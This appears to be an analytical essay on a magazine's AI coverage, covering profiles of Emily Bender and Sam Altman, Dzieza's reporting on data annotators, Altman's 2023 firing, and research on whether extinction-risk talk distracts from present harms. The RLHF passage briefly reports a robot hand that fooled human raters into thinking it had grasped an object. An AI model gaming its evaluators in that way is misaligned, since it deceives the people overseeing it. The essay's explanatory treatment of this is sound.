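Weil quotes the opening of Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", in which he imagines food, housing and education halving in price every two years. She leaves out the tax plan that takes up most of the essay. Altman (2021) argued that AI would do more and more of the work people are paid for, pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shifting power to the owners of companies and land. Taxes on wages would then raise too little, so he proposed taxing companies and land.

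Altman's proposed American Equity Fund would tax large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, paid in shares, and private land at 2.5 percent of its value each year, paid in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult. Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and land $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15 percent because the tax itself would lower prices, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which he rounded to $13,500. On these figures, more than 60 percent of the payment would arrive as shares, whose value could fall.

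The essay bears on Whittaker's complaint. Altman agreed that AI would take work from people and wrote that most would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt. But his remedy would pay novelists whose books were used to train a company's models the same as everyone else. It also depends on Congress passing a very large tax, while the technology, which he called "unstoppable", will arrive whether or not Congress acts.

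In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for releasing AI in stages. He reasoned that releasing weaker models first lets people learn what goes wrong while mistakes still do little harm and gives governments time to write rules, whereas keeping models private until they are very powerful gives society only one chance to deal with them. He added that OpenAI would change course if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race.

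Weil covers Altman's reason for releasing ChatGPT in a few words about the world needing to get used to such systems. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, The Atlantic's 2023 profile, explains his reasoning better. In it, he says that OpenAI could have spent five more years building in private and produced something "jaw-dropping", but that the public would then have had no time to prepare. Weil's profile is better at explaining why people resent him for the release.

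The argument has a serious weakness because gradual release slows the shock only if rivals don't speed up in response, and Google and Meta hurried out their own models after ChatGPT. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacked the promise to change course later. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while it promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point. Because it profits from pumping, such a company might always decide that the time hadn't come.

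### Unnamed friends and a sister

Weil quotes at least six people anonymously, including a friend in Altman's inner circle, a former colleague from OpenAI's early years, a venture capitalist and a Black entrepreneur. She says almost everybody in tech she spoke to wanted anonymity "for fear of Altman's power", which is some evidence of that power. But readers can't judge which of these sources has a grudge. The venture capitalist's remark that Altman is smart "like for a flyover-state community college" is only an insult, and Weil admits that some of the hostility is jealousy.

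None of the unnamed people describes an occasion on which Altman misled them. The former colleague says that "amorality" sometimes distinguishes a winning chief executive, and the friend calls Altman the most ambitious sane person they know.

Weil devotes much of the later part of the article to Altman's estranged sister, Annie, and calls the two "black-mirror opposites". The passage begins with the claim that "families replicate social dynamics", so Annie stands for everyone whom the powerful leave behind. This is the article's most affecting part but its weakest argument. Readers can't check one relative's account of a family quarrel against a short statement from the others, and even a full account wouldn't tell them much about how Altman runs a company. According to the Reuters story in KSL's *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit*, Annie later sued her brother,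 alleging childhood sexual abuse, which he denies, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2026 after she refused a court-ordered examination.

The day after the profile appeared, Fortune (2023) drew on it for a much lighter story about Altman's surprise at his own rise, quoting his remark to Weil about being a midwesterner from "an awkward childhood at best".

### The dismissal and later investigations

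The directors whom Weil had left out of her profile fired Altman less than eight weeks later. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no examples. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust and that his conduct hadn't required his removal. Many people had assumed that the quarrel was about safety, but the board hadn't said so. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Weil's sources hadn't told her about incidents of this kind. Her question looked prescient in November 2023, but little of her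 evidence had suggested that Altman was misleading his board.

His return damaged the promise that the nonprofit could overrule the business. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board reinstated him within five days. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the new board as "entirely subordinate to Altman" and Altman as subordinate to his investors. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and dropped the cap on returns. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

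Two books published in 2025 described what the board had known. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in her biography, *The Optimist*, that Sutskever had sent other directors a long document of alleged lies by Altman, much of it based on messages from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Hao traces the distrust back further in *Gods and Demons*, where she writes that Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic, objected to Altman's secrecy about the Microsoft deal and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Amodei's objections call for some caution because he now runs a competitor, but Sutskever and Murati were working for Altman when they complained.

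In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Marantz headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", nearly the same question as in Weil's print subtitle. They spent a year and a half on it, and Altman gave them numerous interviews, as Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) noted with approval. Many people around Altman told them that he lies habitually. According to Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman*, he often couldn't remember the events in question. The legal site Lawfare, introducing its podcast interview with the two reporters, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), called the article a narrative "with receipts", which Weil's profile mostly lacked.

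Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) objected to the whole line of inquiry, arguing that the industry would demand the same scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown". The events of November 2023 partly support this, since staff and investors who stood to gain a great deal from growth got Altman reinstated. But his honesty still matters, because boards and regulators depend heavily on what a company's head tells them. OpenAI's directors said they had fired him because they couldn't rely on what he told them.

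## How the magazine portrayed the split between critics and builders

Weil's two profiles contrast a prominent critic, Emily Bender, with a prominent builder, Sam Altman. Josh Dzieza's cover story on data annotators, *AI Is a Lot of Work*, doesn't fit neatly on either side.

### Inside the annotation business

Over six months, Dzieza interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world. He also signed up for Remotasks, a website that pays people to label data one task at a time. Most of the annotators he spoke to didn't know that the site belonged to Scale AI, a Silicon Valley company whose customers included OpenAI and the American military.

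His first project was labelling clothes in social-media photos, and the instructions ran to 43 printed pages. A shirt's reflection in a mirror counted as a shirt, and shoes counted but flippers didn't. These absurd-looking rules have a technical cause. A person would skip the reflection, but in the image data a shirt and its reflection are similar patches of pixels, so labelling only one gives the program contradictory examples of shirts. Engineers add a rule whenever they run into a case like this, so the manual keeps growing.

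Chatbot trainers earn more. A woman in Texas, whom Dzieza calls Anna, made about $14 an hour talking all day to Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. Sparrow gave two answers to each message, and she picked the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that look good to a rater, which aren't always the right ones. In an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a virtual robot hand learned to place itself between an object and the people rating it, so that it only seemed to have grabbed the object.

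Pay depended heavily on where people lived. Joe, a graduate in Nairobi, got about $10 for the eight hours it took him to label a few seconds of video for self-driving cars. When Remotasks arrived in Kenya it paid roughly $5 to $10 an hour, but by early 2023 the Kenyans Dzieza interviewed were earning $1 to $3. Americans on the same site generally made $10 to $25, and some specialists elsewhere made $50 or more. Scale's spokesperson said its economists set rates to be fair and competitive. Dzieza's figures come from workers and job listings, so they aren't an industry average. Nobody had a good count of annotators, and the best estimate he found was "millions", from a Google Research paper.

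The work was also unpredictable. Victor, who had started on Remotasks as a student in Nairobi, woke every three hours or so to check for new tasks. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds, with no idea what the labels were for. Projects had code names such as Pillbox Bratwurst, and Dzieza told Marketplace that the tasks were often too small for workers to guess their purpose. Several annotators found out whom they were working for by asking the chatbot they were training. The companies said secrecy protected their products, but it also made it hard for workers to compare wages or prove their experience to another employer.

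Dzieza expected the work to last. He argued that AI systems fail in situations their training data covers poorly, and that each new use brings more such situations. The Online News Association named his feature a finalist for its technology reporting award among medium-sized newsrooms.

### Annotation since 2023

Annotation work did grow, but it changed. Dzieza had reported a disagreement between Altman and Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive. Wang predicted that AI companies would soon spend as many billions on human data as on computing power, and Altman replied that they would need less data as AI improved. Neither was quite right, because the companies do spend billions on data, though far less than on computing, and better models have ended some kinds of annotation while creating demand for others.

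In March 2026, Dzieza returned to the subject for the same two publications with *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*. He explains why the work shifted to professionals. Models had improved quickly at programming because a computer can check automatically whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. There is no such test for a good legal memo or advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics (detailed checklists of what a good answer contains) and use them to grade a model's attempts.

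Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers of this work, in 2023, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people for the article, many of them Mercor workers. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when the company ended the project in November 2025. It then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Three class-action lawsuits accuse Mercor of treating people as independent contractors while closely controlling their work. Mercor says many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job from project work. Some workers do well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

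AI companies also recruit journalists. Nieman Lab reported that the data company Outlier approached Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, through her university's job portal because of her writing and research skills.

*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyans still do underpaid work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and that a group called the Data Labelers Association is organising them. Sama, the contractor that paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label toxic text for OpenAI, announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo, who broke the story of Sama's pay in January 2023, reported for Time that by November 2026 the company was closing down and blaming lawsuits (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor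 Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). More than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are still seeking redress over their conditions, according to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Publicity helped the workers organise, but it didn't keep the jobs in Nairobi. Joe had expected this in 2023, when he told Dzieza that the companies move to whichever region suits their costs.

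### Who speaks in the three features

| Feature | Critics | People who build or sell AI | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil on Bender | Bender, Dennett, Butler | Manning, who invests in AI; Altman only through tweets and public remarks | None |
| Dzieza on annotators | Milagros Miceli, who studies data work; Sonam Jindal of the nonprofit Partnership on AI | Edwin Chen of the data company Surge AI; Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind | More than two dozen |
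| Weil on Altman | Whittaker, Khlaaf, Sadowski | Altman; Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director; unnamed associates | None |

In both profiles, Weil mostly treats critics as experts and asks what they think, but more often asks what builders want. She mentions Manning's stake in a venture fund and Altman's cars and houses, and lets Sadowski compare Altman's ambitions with Elon Musk's. It is fair to ask about the interests of people with money and power, but she does so unevenly, and a financial interest such as Manning's doesn't settle who is right. Dzieza is more even-handed. He reports Chen's secrecy about how Surge finds workers, but also lets him explain why annotators can't judge a joke by majority vote.

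Weil doesn't interview an extinction-risk researcher for either profile. In the Bender profile, the danger to humanity appears mainly in Altman's "lights out" remark. In the Altman profile, he talks about the danger on tour, and Khlaaf and Sadowski criticise him for it. That profile mentions neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, though both had appeared months earlier. Weil describes effective altruism, a movement to which many extinction-risk researchers belong, as an ideology that "imagined a Rapture-esque singularity". The movement is better known for funding malaria nets, and many of its members have never believed in a singularity.

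Because of this omission, readers of the September profile get the case for extinction risk from Altman, whom the article has taught them to distrust, and they may reasonably dismiss it as salesmanship. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had left Google that May to warn about the same danger. A paragraph from him would have shown that someone without Altman's interests shared the worry.

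Dzieza's feature includes people who work on controlling AI, though he never presents them that way. He describes a 2018 proposal, co-written by Irving, in which two AIs debate and a human judges the winner. He also describes the problem of "scalable oversight", which is how people can check a model's work once its mistakes become hard to spot. Paul Christiano, a well-known extinction-risk researcher, was the lead author on the robot-hand experiment. RLHF, the technique behind Anna's job, therefore came partly from people trying to keep AI under human control. Weil's profiles give little sign that the labour story and the safety story overlap so much.

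All three features mention underpaid Kenyan workers, but only Dzieza talks to any. Weil's first profile mentions workers who made $2 an hour tagging descriptions of things like bestiality so that OpenAI could filter them out. In the later profile, Whittaker speaks of "precarious Kenyan workers" who still have PTSD. Both profiles use the workers as evidence for someone else's argument. Dzieza reports the workers' own views, though most of the Kenyans in his article had worked for Remotasks, not Sama. One of them, Victor, calls himself a "fanatic" about AI and took up annotation to help bring about a future without work. When someone posted the Time story about Sama in one of his WhatsApp groups, people were angry that such profitable companies paid so little. He later disguised his location to earn Malaysian rates, double the Kenyan ones. Victor shares the builders' goal but objects to the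 wages they pay, so he fits neither of Weil's two camps.

Intelligencer covered the daily news. Its page for the Bender profile linked to Herrman's December 2022 article on ChatGPT as related reading. When OpenAI dismissed Altman, the site ran Chas Danner's report "Why Was Sam Altman Fired as CEO of OpenAI?" Many people were guessing that day, and the site sensibly acknowledged in the report's summary that it was "not fully clear why".

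### Was there a "schism"?

While the magazine set critics against builders, other journalists were writing about a split between ethics critics and extinction-risk researchers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas link the wider attention this split received to the pause letter of March 2023, which some researchers criticised for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already doing harm.

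The letter had cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, objected in a statement at the end of March. They said that the harms of AI already exist and come from the people and companies that deploy it, and they wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, but thought its fearmongering overshadowed them.

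By July, journalists were asking Bender about the "schism". She answered in a blog post, whose opening OODA Loop reprinted, that the word implies a whole that has broken apart, and that there had never been one. She has a point, since research on biased algorithms and research on runaway machines developed largely separately, with different founders and funders. But she also describes the other group as making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'", which puts the two camps as far apart as any journalist had.

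Bristow and colleagues also reject the binary, but they argue that the two communities overlap and that there are many views on AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a good example. In 2020 he called language models "randomized parrots," a phrase Bender credits as an inspiration for her own. He is also one of the best-known researchers on the danger of losing control of AI, and he signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. These views were compatible because he feared what later systems might do, whether or not the language models of 2020 understood anything. A shared metaphor doesn't make the two groups one movement, so Bender's historical point still holds. But Russell's example does count against the idea that only people fooled by chatbots worry about extinction.

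*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, defends the worry about AI doomsday against a Nature editorial that had urged people to stop talking about it. Its argument is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. An airline doesn't ignore a fault just because it probably won't cause a crash. This is persuasive up to a point, but people can invent endless catastrophes, so someone still has to show that this one is more likely than most. The ethics critics reply that nobody had shown this.

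### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ethics critics also claim that dramatic warnings draw attention away from bias, low pay and misinformation. Most evidence for this had been anecdotal until Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential threats, another about present harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

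The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result does favour the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of tests. In June the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The June figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

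*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the result from the perspective of people worried about extinction risk. It objects to Hoes's use of "sci-fi doom" in announcing the paper, and takes the phrase as a sign that any bias she had was against the finding. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

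The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics are often more worried about where companies and governments put their money, which a survey can't show. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out that big AI companies were investing in safety research even as they cut the teams dealing with harm from current products. That pattern fits the distraction claim, but technology companies were cutting many kinds of staff that year, so those teams might have been cut anyway.

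The relevant test for a magazine is how it affects readers' opinions. Writing in Fortune about Dzieza's feature, Meyer mentioned fears of extinction and the mistreatment of annotators in the same sentence. Hoes and Gilardi's evidence suggests that Weil could have quoted an extinction-risk researcher without making her readers care less about annotators' wages in Nairobi.

### The magazine's later coverage

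In 2023, Blake Lemoine introduced Weil to the question of whether a chatbot could be conscious. Soon after describing their meeting over tea, she imagined a reasonable person saying that "life is full of crackpots". The magazine returned to the question in November 2025 with Jeff Wise's article "Is ChatGPT Conscious?"

Dzieza's reporting on Mercor also made him a finalist at the Online Journalism Awards, for a pair of stories under the title *The invisible labor of AI*. His 2026 feature is about people much closer to the magazine's readers. A screenwriter told him that an Emmy-winning documentary-maker had described the job as "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave".

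Dzieza also had to take the builders' progress more seriously. In 2023, Anna felt safe from automation because her chatbot still did strange things. By late 2025, a man with a master's degree in linguistics, hired to write questions that a model couldn't answer, was struggling to finish one a week. The project ended, and he had been out of work for five months when Dzieza spoke to him.

Dzieza still doubts the larger promise. He sees a tension between companies' predictions of general intelligence and their spending on automating one task at a time. The tension may be smaller than he suggests, since a company that expected AGI in a few years would still want to sell a better legal assistant in the meantime. But the spending supports his account of AI's effect on work in 2026, in which professionals were losing steady jobs and then competing for short contracts to train the AI replacing them.
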